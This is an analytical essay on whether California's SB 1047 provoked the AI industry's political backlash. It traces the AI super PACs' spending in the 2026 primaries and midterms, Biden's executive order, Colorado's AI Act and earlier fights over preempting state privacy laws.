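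None of these statements mentions SB 1047. They name California only as one of four states where the network planned to start work, along with New York, Illinois and Ohio. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois had all considered frontier model bills. That August, SB 53 was still before California's legislature, and New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's decision. But those three states had also passed or proposed many other AI laws, so the list does not show which kind of law worried the founders most. The phrase "vast force" comes closest to stating a backlash motive. It resembles the complaints that Ball and others made about a network of safety groups during the SB 1047 fight, though Moffatt and Vlasto named nobody.

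### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC in the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, summarized the method as raising a very large sum, using it to punish a few candidates who want regulation the donors oppose, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. The punishments matter most, because other politicians see them. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a crypto-sceptical Ohio senator, and he lost his seat. It also spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary.

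Andreessen Horowitz was one of the largest donors to Fairshake, whose spokesman was Vlasto. Porter lost her primary in March 2024, weeks before most critics had heard of SB 1047. The firm was therefore already funding this kind of politics, on another subject, when the fight over Wiener's bill began. This weakens the strong version of the backlash claim, because the firm already knew how to organize. The middle version, that the bill was part of the reason the firm applied the method to AI, is still possible.

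Among the founders, Andreessen Horowitz led the public campaign against SB 1047, and the bill's supporters believed that Conway had lobbied against it in private. Brockman, Lonsdale and Perplexity had no prominent public role in that fight. The bill could have drawn any of these three into politics, but none of them cited it at the launch.

### Where did the $125 million come from?

Leading the Future says it raised more than $125 million in 2025 and began 2026 with more than $70 million in the bank, figures that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* repeated. The committees' filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) show much less, with $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million on hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Nearly all of the disclosed money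 came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each, and the Brockmans, who gave $25 million. Perplexity reportedly gave $100,000.

Some of the missing money may have gone to the nonprofit arm, and the $125 million probably also included pledges. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026. The group expected a second $25 million from the Brockmans, which would have brought the four instalments to $100 million, but the Brockmans never paid it.

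The money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarized Sledge's analysis. American Mission paid $17.4 million to one of them and Think Big paid $21.3 million to another, for services ranging from ad production to consulting. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that this hid the consultants and advertisers who did the work. Leading the Future has said that its methods are legal. The FEC lacked the quorum to act on the complaint.

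### Meta's own committees

Meta set up its own committees instead of joining Leading the Future. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, supports candidates of both parties and aims partly to counter state AI regulation, as Gold reported. The other is Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which Meta planned to give tens of millions of dollars for candidates friendly to AI, according to Particle News' *ai backers launch 100 million election drive as meta forms california pac*.

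The California committee is the most direct sign that a company that fought SB 1047 went on to build an organization aimed at the same legislature. But Meta had other reasons to build it, because legislators were also considering bills on social media and many other uses of AI. Meta could have wanted allies in the legislature even if nobody had proposed rules for frontier models.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

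Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Carson's advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had written to SB 1047's opponents in Congress after the veto.

Public First is structured much like its rival, with super PACs for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action. By September 2026 Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts could not pay for election work, but gifts that cover a group's other costs make it easier for the group to spend the rest of its money on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

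The two largest networks both got most of their known money from people with a large financial interest in AI, but they disagreed about how strictly the government should regulate it. A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, joined the pro-regulation side in June 2026, explicitly to oppose industry super PACs.

### Why Alex Bores was the first target

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District. Bellan (2025) reported the choice on 17 November in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Bores, a computer scientist who once worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, the same month the network's first ads against Bores appeared.

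His platform went further than his bill. He proposed independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch, and in April he added a tax on AI companies to compensate people who lost their jobs. Leading the Future's ads instead attacked him mainly for his support from rival super PACs and his ties to Palantir, which was co-founded by Lonsdale, one of the group's founding donors. He had worked at Palantir and taken donations from its employees.

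By late June Bores was still the only candidate the network had opposed, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, which compared the campaign to Fairshake's treatment of Brown. Both campaigns were meant to warn other politicians. Bores wrote a close successor to SB 1047, and the network could have attacked someone who wrote a law on hiring software or deepfakes instead, so its choice of target is good evidence that frontier safety laws mattered to it.

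The choice to oppose Bores is weaker evidence of a grudge about SB 1047 itself. Wiener, who wrote that bill and SB 53, was running for the US House in the same election, and the network had not opposed him by California's primary on 2 June. If resentment had driven the choice, Wiener would have been the obvious target. Opposing Bores had practical advantages. The prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10 percent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race, so the network would probably be able to claim a victory. His bill was also still awaiting Hochul's signature, while Newsom had already signed SB 53 that autumn. The network may have hoped to influence Hochul, though no public evidence shows that it tried.

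### What $27 million did in New York

Bores's opponent, Micah Lasher, was a fellow Assembly member with stronger establishment support. He was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and had been Hochul's policy director, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent heavily on his behalf. Transformer's account gives the main amounts:

| Source of money | Purpose | Amount |
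|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |

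Employees of AI companies gave another $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. Other counts differ a little. Bloomberg News put Public First's spending for Bores at $15 million, while Sledge put the two big networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. AI groups spent about $27 million in total, and the pro-safety groups spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. Adding Michael Bloomberg's money makes the two sides roughly equal, so it is misleading to say that the better-funded candidate lost.

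Lasher won on 23 June 2026 with about 39 percent of the vote. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* put Bores at 34 percent, while Transformer's slightly earlier count had him at 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, finished far behind in third.

It is unclear whether the attack ads defeated Bores. He was nine points behind in an independent poll in April, but in May's polls the gap was four points or less, and some showed him ahead. His odds on Kalshi had risen to 31 percent by the day before the vote. These gains suggest that the ads were not destroying his campaign. The ads also brought him national press coverage and much of the $19 million that safety groups spent on his behalf. But he might have gained even more without the ads, and most of his allies' money arrived late. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate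 the issue of AI". A losing candidate has reason to see it that way, although the polls and the odds partly support him.

The network gained little on policy from Lasher's victory. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either "big AI company" that had taken an interest in the seat. According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, he had also promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, a policy that Leading the Future campaigns against. Leading the Future responded to the result with a general statement of its priorities and did not boast.

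Other legislators could conclude that writing a frontier safety law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising, which would frighten most state politicians, and more than twice that amount in support. Those who hear about both may be less intimidated than Fairshake's example had suggested, but few can count on Anthropic's donors taking an interest.

### A quiet autumn

Both networks spent much less after the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, though its committees still held $34 million. Public First had spent $1.1 million, nearly all of it in the previous few days. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The only one Leading the Future spent on was in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican.

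Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated public anger over data centres and automation. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. The true effect is surely smaller, because the Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll and people asked about a disliked donor usually say it matters to them.

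Strategy also explains some of the retreat. Leading the Future saw primaries as the better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI policy, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relayed TechCrunch's reporting. In districts where one party always wins, the primary decides who takes the seat, and far fewer people vote in it. A group that wants grateful members of Congress would therefore spend its money on primaries even if AI were popular.

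### The November results

Voters gave Democrats control of both houses on 3 November. Both AI networks claimed success. The fullest comparison is Bloomberg's count from later that week, which NDTV Profit carried:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
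| Races still uncalled | 2 | None reported |
| Share elected | 85 percent, or up to 90 percent with both uncalled races | 59 percent |

One of the two uncalled races was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future supported the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. Leading the Future's win rate was between 85 and 90 percent regardless of the results in those two races.

The spending totals cover different things. Sledge's FEC figures, combined with TechCrunch's count of $27.4 million for Leading the Future, imply that Public First spent about $23 million on primaries, far less than the $63 million it claims for the whole election. The remainder presumably includes issue advertising, final-week spending and grants to other groups, such as the $3 million Public First gave to a committee supporting Wiener. Leading the Future's total probably contains similar items.

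### Why the win rate misleads

A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. If 40 of its 48 candidates run in seats where their party has a 97 percent chance of winning, and the other eight are in even contests, about 43 should win even if the super PAC's money makes no difference. Leading the Future's 41 to 43 wins are what one would expect from such a list.

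Its actual list of candidates was similar. In spring 2026 it spent $1.5 million supporting Republicans in three districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa that Fox News described as reliably Republican. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that it also supported Trump-endorsed front-runners for the Senate in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, as well as Jay Obernolte. Obernolte, a Republican, later introduced the FRONTIER Act. Many of the candidates it supported had little record on AI.

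Money can change who wins a safe seat if it arrives before the primary. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who also had help from crypto and pro-Israel groups and won a crowded Democratic primary in Illinois. It spent another $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans who won or reached runoffs. Its influence is hard to measure because we don't know how those primaries would have gone without it, and for most of them nobody published odds before and after the money arrived.

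The network did badly in the closer general elections. Graham lost, as did Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, two House candidates on whom American Mission had spent more than $500,000 each. Flint was running in one of the "reliably Republican" districts. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, concluded that most of the network's competitive candidates had lost. Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, was an exception, winning a hotly contested race after receiving more than $300,000 of support in the primaries.

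Public First's lower win rate is also a poor measure of failure, because the group supported fewer candidates and took more risks, including on several Republicans who lost in a very good year for Democrats. One of its clearest successes was in a North Carolina primary in March, where it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger.

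### Wiener, Rutinel and Graham

Two legislators who wrote major state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Wiener was elected in California, two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Manny Rutinel, who had promoted Colorado's AI law in its legislature, won the state's 8th District after making the law central to his campaign.

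Their wins show that people who write AI laws can still reach Congress against an organized opposition with more than $50 million. They do not prove that writing AI laws attracts votes, because both candidates also benefited from a strong Democratic year. The two will now be able to take part in the debate over preemption as members of a Democratic majority in Congress.

Graham's defeat was Leading the Future's largest embarrassment. Trump had picked her for the race and had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but she got 46.5 percent of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned for stronger online protections for children. Bloomberg found that Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Graham. Miller and colleagues reported $4.8 million and attributed it to a closely linked new super PAC, Building the Future, while TechCrunch divided the same sum between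 that group and American Mission.

Fairshake also lost in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million against Brown when he ran for the Senate again, and he won, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported. Fairshake's victory over him in 2024 had been the main advertisement for the model that Leading the Future copied. That election had favoured Republicans, and the method had not been tested until 2026 in one that didn't.

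### What voters thought of AI

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling that WIRED cited, 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

These figures exaggerate how much AI decided the election. A voter can call several issues a major factor, and other polls suggest that voters do not yet rank AI among their most important issues. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and this time voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The result in South Carolina would have been remarkable in any case, and it does not show how many people voted against AI money.

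Much of the hostility also had little to do with the subject of SB 1047. People objected to data centres near their homes, rising electricity bills and the loss of jobs. However, a series of cyberattacks involving AI that year resembled the harms Wiener had warned about, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of extinction in his victory speech. General support for regulation predated all of this. In a Gallup poll in September 2025, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development.

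### What did the money buy?

Some of the winners Leading the Future had backed had already disappointed it. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, said after his election that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, stayed closer to the network's position and stressed the need to protect innovation.

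To block strict federal rules, however, the network needs only a minority of senators or a presidential veto. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". But the same threshold protects California's laws from preemption, and by December 2026 Leading the Future had achieved nothing toward the aim it had announced most often, a single national standard.

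### Was the industry still united?

Anthropic had never been part of the united front, and by the autumn of 2026 some of the people who had built Leading the Future were leaving it.

The New York Times reported on 30 September that Greg Brockman and his wife had not made their promised second donation of $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, and The Wall Street Journal published a similar account (both summarized in Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future had told the Times that it expected the money in the first quarter. In June, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused. Brockman's representative and Leading the Future declined to comment.

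Brockman probably wrote his message before the Bores vote, although Bloomberg placed this reversal after it. On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post about the company's politics, according to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman's message came ten days after publication, so unless the company held the post back for nearly two weeks, he had given up on further donations before Bores lost on 23 June. Employees had been complaining that the company's leaders were using the super PAC to block regulation, and in July a group of them promised more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance.

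Conway left Leading the Future in mid-October. He was the only Democratic donor it had named, and his spokesperson said he would not give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democratic Party. His departure suggests that partisanship was becoming as much of a strain as AI policy, at a time when Andreessen and Horowitz were giving mainly to Republicans. Trump's White House, meanwhile, disliked the network's support for Democrats.

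OpenAI's position had also moved, at least in tone. On 9 September, Reuters reported that the company had called for mandatory national safety rules, a real change from its voluntary proposal of March 2025. This did not mean OpenAI had adopted Wiener's view of the states, since a company can want strict national rules partly because they would replace fifty sets of state rules.

In October, Public First's spokesman said of Leading the Future that "its biggest backers are walking away". Brockman and Conway were leaving, but the two biggest backers, Andreessen and Horowitz, had stayed. They had given $50 million by then, twice as much as the Brockmans. Leading the Future said it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign. With Brockman's money gone and Conway working elsewhere, it depended more than ever on Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that had led the public campaign against SB 1047.

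## What else could have produced the opposition?

Four other factors could have produced an organized opposition to AI regulation even without SB 1047. Investors were fighting a federal executive order before Wiener introduced the bill, and states were writing hundreds of other AI bills. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Technology companies have also long asked Congress to override state laws they dislike.

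### Biden's executive order and Horowitz's pledge

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. He directed federal agencies to develop testing guidelines for AI models and required companies to tell the government when they trained the largest models, starting at 10^26 operations, the figure Wiener later used in SB 1047.

Andreessen Horowitz objected to Biden's executive order on AI within days. Academics and startup founders also signed its letter to Biden, which *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2024) dates to 3 November. The Press Herald named Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Martin Casado, the a16z partner who later fought SB 1047, said that reporting to the government would probably make new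 technology harder and more expensive to develop. He described AI engineers and founders as a "silent majority" who had kept out of politics to work on their companies, and said the order had shown them that regulation could arrive sooner than they expected.

Opponents of SB 1047 told almost the same story the following summer, when Midha said that founders felt blindsided and Chau wrote that academics and industry had previously had little reason to approach legislators. The two accounts don't fit together well, because if Biden's order had already mobilized the silent majority, Wiener's bill should not have surprised it. The order probably mobilized a small group of investors and chief executives, and the bill reached many more people who worked for or with them.

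Some of the same people led the opposition both times. Garry Tan of Y Combinator complained in November 2023 about "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy", and Andrew Ng said he regretted not pushing back harder against fears of existential risk.

On 14 December 2023 Ben Horowitz, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Politics and the Future* (Horowitz, 2023) that the firm would "for the first time, get involved with politics" by financially supporting candidates who shared its views on technology. He described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone who favoured a future built on technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies". On AI, he wanted the government to hold systems to society's existing rules "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used in Biden's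 order to determine which models companies had to report. So eight weeks before Wiener introduced his bill, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms had promised to spend against politicians who supported the kind of rules in the bill.

Tech Policy Press doubted that any of this was new, since Marc Andreessen had long made political donations. That history makes the announcement less of a turning point, but it also means the founders were involved in politics even earlier.

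Horowitz was still lobbying in Washington against the reporting threshold on 6 February 2024, the day before Wiener introduced SB 1047. He argued that the government would find it too difficult to enforce, according to Axios (2024). In March, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the order before a House committee, testifying that Biden had imposed new burdens on AI and on software development generally without authorization from Congress (Chilson, 2024).

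Wiener had published an outline of his bill in September 2023, so Horowitz could have had it in mind when he wrote about FLOPs. But Biden's order is a much more likely target. It was new and applied nationally, and a16z had just written to the president about it, whereas according to Wiener the firm engaged with his bill later than Y Combinator did.

This record refutes the strong version of the backlash claim, because a wealthy firm was already fighting rules for large models and had promised campaign money. But that firm's plans explain only part of what followed. Much of its early political money went to cryptocurrency, through Fairshake, and Horowitz's statement did not commit the firm to a separate super PAC for AI.

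The firm's plans also don't explain OpenAI's shift. In late 2023 the large developers publicly supported some regulation. Sam Altman had asked Congress for it that May, and after Biden's order he said he supported rules for established companies working on powerful models, as long as governments didn't damage competition. Less than two years later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped Andreessen Horowitz launch Leading the Future. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 came in between and may have been a step in that change, although the company consistently said it preferred federal rules and Brockman gave his money personally.

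### Colorado and the other thousand bills

Complaints about a patchwork of state laws depend on there being many such laws, and the number of proposals was rising before most people had heard of SB 1047. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, gives totals for 2023 and 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and for 2025 in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *AI Measures Expected at Forefront for State Legislatures in 2025* (2024) includes a separate count by BSA, the software industry's trade group.

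| Year | Bills introduced, MultiState | Bills enacted, MultiState | Bills introduced, BSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Fewer than 200 | No figure | 191 |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | At least 407 |
| 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | No figure |

The two 2024 totals differ because there is no agreed definition of an AI bill. MultiState's definition includes bills on facial recognition, self-driving cars and committees to study AI. By either count, the number at least doubled in 2024, and most legislatures do the bulk of their work in the first half of the year. SB 1047 was one bill among hundreds and can't have caused that increase.

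The totals also make the burden on companies look larger than it was. David Sacks cited "1,200" bills when he defended preemption, according to a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that disputed the administration's account. MultiState found that only 26 of the 136 laws states enacted in 2025 placed duties on private companies developing or using AI, while 65 dealt with deepfakes.

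Frontier models were a small part of state AI legislation in 2025. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted 210 bills that could affect private companies. Frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9 percent of them, and AI safety for another 5.4 percent. Bills on high-risk uses and automated decisions made up 11.7 percent. Colorado's was the best-known law of that type.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024, four days before the California Senate passed SB 1047. The two had little in common. Colorado's act dealt with discrimination by software that helps make "consequential decisions" about people in areas like jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare. It placed duties on companies that used such software as well as those that built it. They would have had to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, assess each system's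 impact, adopt a policy for managing its risks and disclose information to the state attorney general.

Polis signed Colorado's AI act "with reservations", as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. His main objection was that most discrimination law targets intentional conduct, while this act regulated results regardless of intent. According to R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, he also asked for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt" varying state burdens. A year later he supported the moratorium in Congress, and his office said it would give Congress several years to write a national policy, as the Reason Foundation reported. A governor who had helped create the patchwork thus wanted Washington to remove it, for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

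Business groups had fought Colorado's bill before the governor signed it. The Consumer Technology Association asked him to reject it, and a group of smaller AI developers told the state's legislators that it would put "untenable burdens" on startups. By 10 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) was citing Colorado as a warning to other states. That August a reporter who had attended the national conference of state legislators thought a dozen more states might be preparing versions of the act, according to LexisNexis' *AI at NCSL Summit, AI Enactments in IL & More* (2024). No state enacted a law like Colorado's in 2025. Virginia came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed its bill. Connecticut's Senate passed a bill that had been reduced mostly to disclosure rules, and it never became law.

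Business as a whole complained more about these bills than about frontier rules. KQED noted that California's discrimination bill, AB 2930, drew opponents from a wider range of industries than SB 1047 did. An insurer or drug company that screens job applicants with software would have had to obey AB 2930, but was very unlikely to spend $100 million training a model. AI developers and their investors, however, campaigned hardest against SB 1047, and in March 2025 TechNet and OpenAI asked for relief from state frontier rules specifically.

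The Trump administration sided with business in general. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December order against state AI laws, gives only one example of a bad state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and does not mention California or catastrophic risk. It does tell the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, which could include SB 53. The Institute for Family Studies also listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws the administration had criticized. Frontier AI laws were a target, but a secondary one in the order itself.

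Colorado was also the first state to face the federal government in court over an AI law. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **9 April 2026:** Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the act would force it to make its Grok model express Colorado's idea of fairness.
- **24 April:** The Justice Department moved to join the case. It argued that the act would push companies into making decisions based on race and sex.
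- **27 April:** A magistrate judge put enforcement on hold. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to this, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* explains, so the order says little about who would have won.
- **14 May:** Polis signed the replacement, which the legislature had passed by 57–6 and 34–1. It takes effect in January 2027.

Musk had supported SB 1047, so his company's suit illustrates that opposition to discrimination rules and opposition to frontier safety rules came from overlapping but different groups, with different reasons. Colorado's act and its imitators can explain most of the preemption campaign's breadth, including a moratorium that covered hiring software and rent-setting algorithms. They explain much less about why AI developers singled out frontier laws.

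### The 2024 election

On 5 July 2024, while a16z was campaigning against SB 1047, the firm's founders published their political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). *The Little Tech Agenda* called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups and promised to fight it "with all of our resources". The founders' examples were federal. They complained that agencies were using investigations and threats against blockchain companies and starting to do the same to AI, that regulators were pressing banks to drop startups and stopping big companies from buying them, that federal purchasing favoured incumbents, and that the government had proposed a tax on unrealized capital gains. They did not mention California or SB 1047.

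Eleven days later they endorsed Trump on their podcast. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, summarized their reasons as taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen called a proposed tax on the unrealized gains of people with more than $100 million "the final straw for me", warning that founders would have to sell parts of their companies to pay it. Axios, in *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024), described their frustration with crypto policy as the most personal. Their complaint about AI concerned Biden's executive order, which Andreessen said would create "an OPEC of AI" by handing control to a few large companies. He also said that White House officials had told the firm the government could classify whole areas of mathematics, as it had done with nuclear physics. This is his account of a private conversation, and he may have left out some qualifications.

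The omission of SB 1047 is significant but easy to overstate. Presidents don't sign or veto California bills, so a presidential endorsement had little reason to mention one. The agenda is better evidence because it was a general statement of what the firm would fight for. It had room for SB 1047 but left it out, even though the firm was fighting that bill harder than any other that week. Perhaps the firm saw SB 1047 as a local case of a problem it had already identified in Washington.

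Other investors moved towards Trump at about the same time. David Sacks hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that brought in $12 million, and Fortune (2024) listed Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia among Trump's endorsers, along with Musk. Musk's endorsement is hard to attribute to AI safety rules, since he came out in favour of SB 1047 the following month. Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024) connected the a16z endorsement to the political giving that Horowitz had promised in late 2023. The industry as a whole did not switch sides, and some venture capitalists organized for Kamala Harris.

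No other rival cause explains as much of the federal campaign as Trump's election. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and he revoked it in January 2025. The rest of his AI policy, including his choice of adviser, the consultation in which industry asked for preemption, and the December order against state laws, followed from his administration's desire for as few rules as possible. If Harris had won, industry would still have asked for preemption, but a moratorium would have needed Democratic support and there would have been no executive order against state laws. Trump's election explains less about the super PACs, since donors who already have the president's support have less need to buy influence in Congress.

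The moratorium's defeat may explain the timing. Leading the Future launched eight weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 against it and nearly eleven months after Newsom's veto. The vote had shown the industry that a sympathetic president was not enough and that it had few dependable allies in either party. None of the founders gave this as a reason in the launch statements, but they promised to build support in both parties for a national policy.

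### What happened after California's laws of 2018

California has provoked campaigns for federal preemption before. In 2018 it passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people see the data companies hold about them and refuse its sale. Within months, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM were lobbying the first Trump administration for a federal law that would override it, according to CIO Dive. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected in *Don’t Be Fooled by the Tech Industry’s Push for Federal Privacy Legislation* that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association, whose members included Amazon, Google and Uber, had asked Congress for the same thing.

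The companies had previously resisted federal privacy legislation, and Democrats noticed when they began to support it. Senator Maria Cantwell asked industry witnesses whether they had come "just because we don't like the California law", according to AdExchanger's *Senators Talk Federal Privacy Regs*. The Intercept (2018) reported that Senator Brian Schatz called preemption of state rules "the holy grail". According to EFF, a digital rights organization, TechNet was among the groups that wanted a national privacy law to override stronger state ones. TechNet made its request about frontier models less than seven years after California's privacy law passed.

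A second California law of 2018 restored net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, after federal regulators had repealed it. Scott Wiener wrote the law, and internet providers said they would struggle to comply with a patchwork of state rules. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 30 September, and the Trump administration's Justice Department sued California the same day, claiming that the state was burdening federal deregulatory policy. The providers' objection and the lawsuit both came more than five years before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

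In August 2024, when opponents of SB 1047 were telling him to leave the subject to Congress, he told Obsolete that the companies saying "don't go to the state level, do it at the federal level" are the same ones "making it impossible for Congress". He pointed out that Congress still had not passed a national privacy law six years after California did, and that telecom and cable companies had killed a federal net neutrality effort before he wrote his own net neutrality bill.

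Wiener was defending a bill, and he treated several industries as one. His remark fairly describes the privacy case up to 2018. It is less accurate after that, because companies did ask Congress for a privacy law, as long as it was weak and preempted state laws. Congress failed to pass one partly because Schatz and other Democrats refused to give up California's protections for it. The same disagreement over whether states could go further than federal law stalled the FRONTIER Act in late 2026. Federal legislation can stall this way even if companies don't oppose every federal rule.

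The comparison with privacy makes it less likely that SB 1047 was unusually provocative. Industry asked for preemption when California regulated privacy, so a similar request was to be expected when states regulated AI. But the privacy case also shows that a single California law can set the terms of a national debate. Fortune (2019) reported that "California" kept coming up at House and Senate privacy hearings. A supporter of the middle version of the backlash claim could say that SB 1047 set the terms of the AI debate in the same way.

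California's privacy law, however, was about to take effect, and companies faced real costs if Congress did nothing. SB 1047 had already been vetoed when the industry asked for preemption. In 2025 the closest counterpart to the privacy law was Colorado's act, which was scheduled to take effect. That fits the December order, in which Trump used Colorado as his example, better than it fits the idea of a federal campaign organized around SB 1047.

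### Taking SB 1047 out of the timeline

Suppose Wiener had introduced no AI bill in 2024 and nobody else in California had introduced one like it. Biden's order, Colorado's act, the growth in state bills and the election would all still have happened. The table gives a judgment on which later events would have followed anyway.

| Event | Expected without SB 1047? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz funds election campaigns | Yes | Horowitz had announced it in December 2023 |
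| The firm's founders endorse Trump | Yes | They cited taxes, crypto and Biden's order |
| Trump revokes Biden's order | Yes | He had promised to |
| Lawsuits against Colorado's act | Yes | They concerned discrimination rules |
| A broad moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Probably | Thierer's proposal, Colorado's act and a Republican Congress were enough |
| The executive order against state AI laws | Probably | It followed the failure of preemption in Congress |
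| A large AI super PAC by the 2026 midterms | Probably, perhaps later or smaller | Donors had Fairshake to copy and had lost the moratorium vote |
| Requests in March 2025 for relief from state frontier laws | Doubtful | SB 1047 was the only such bill a legislature had passed |
| SB 53 in its 2025 form | No | Newsom's post-veto working group informed it |
| Alex Bores as the first super PAC target | Doubtful | The network chose him after he sponsored a successor to SB 1047 |

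The opposition's interest in state frontier laws is its hardest feature to explain without SB 1047. No state had such a law in force in March 2025, yet TechNet and OpenAI asked for relief from frontier laws in particular. Six months earlier, SB 1047 had needed only Newsom's signature to impose its duties on the companies.

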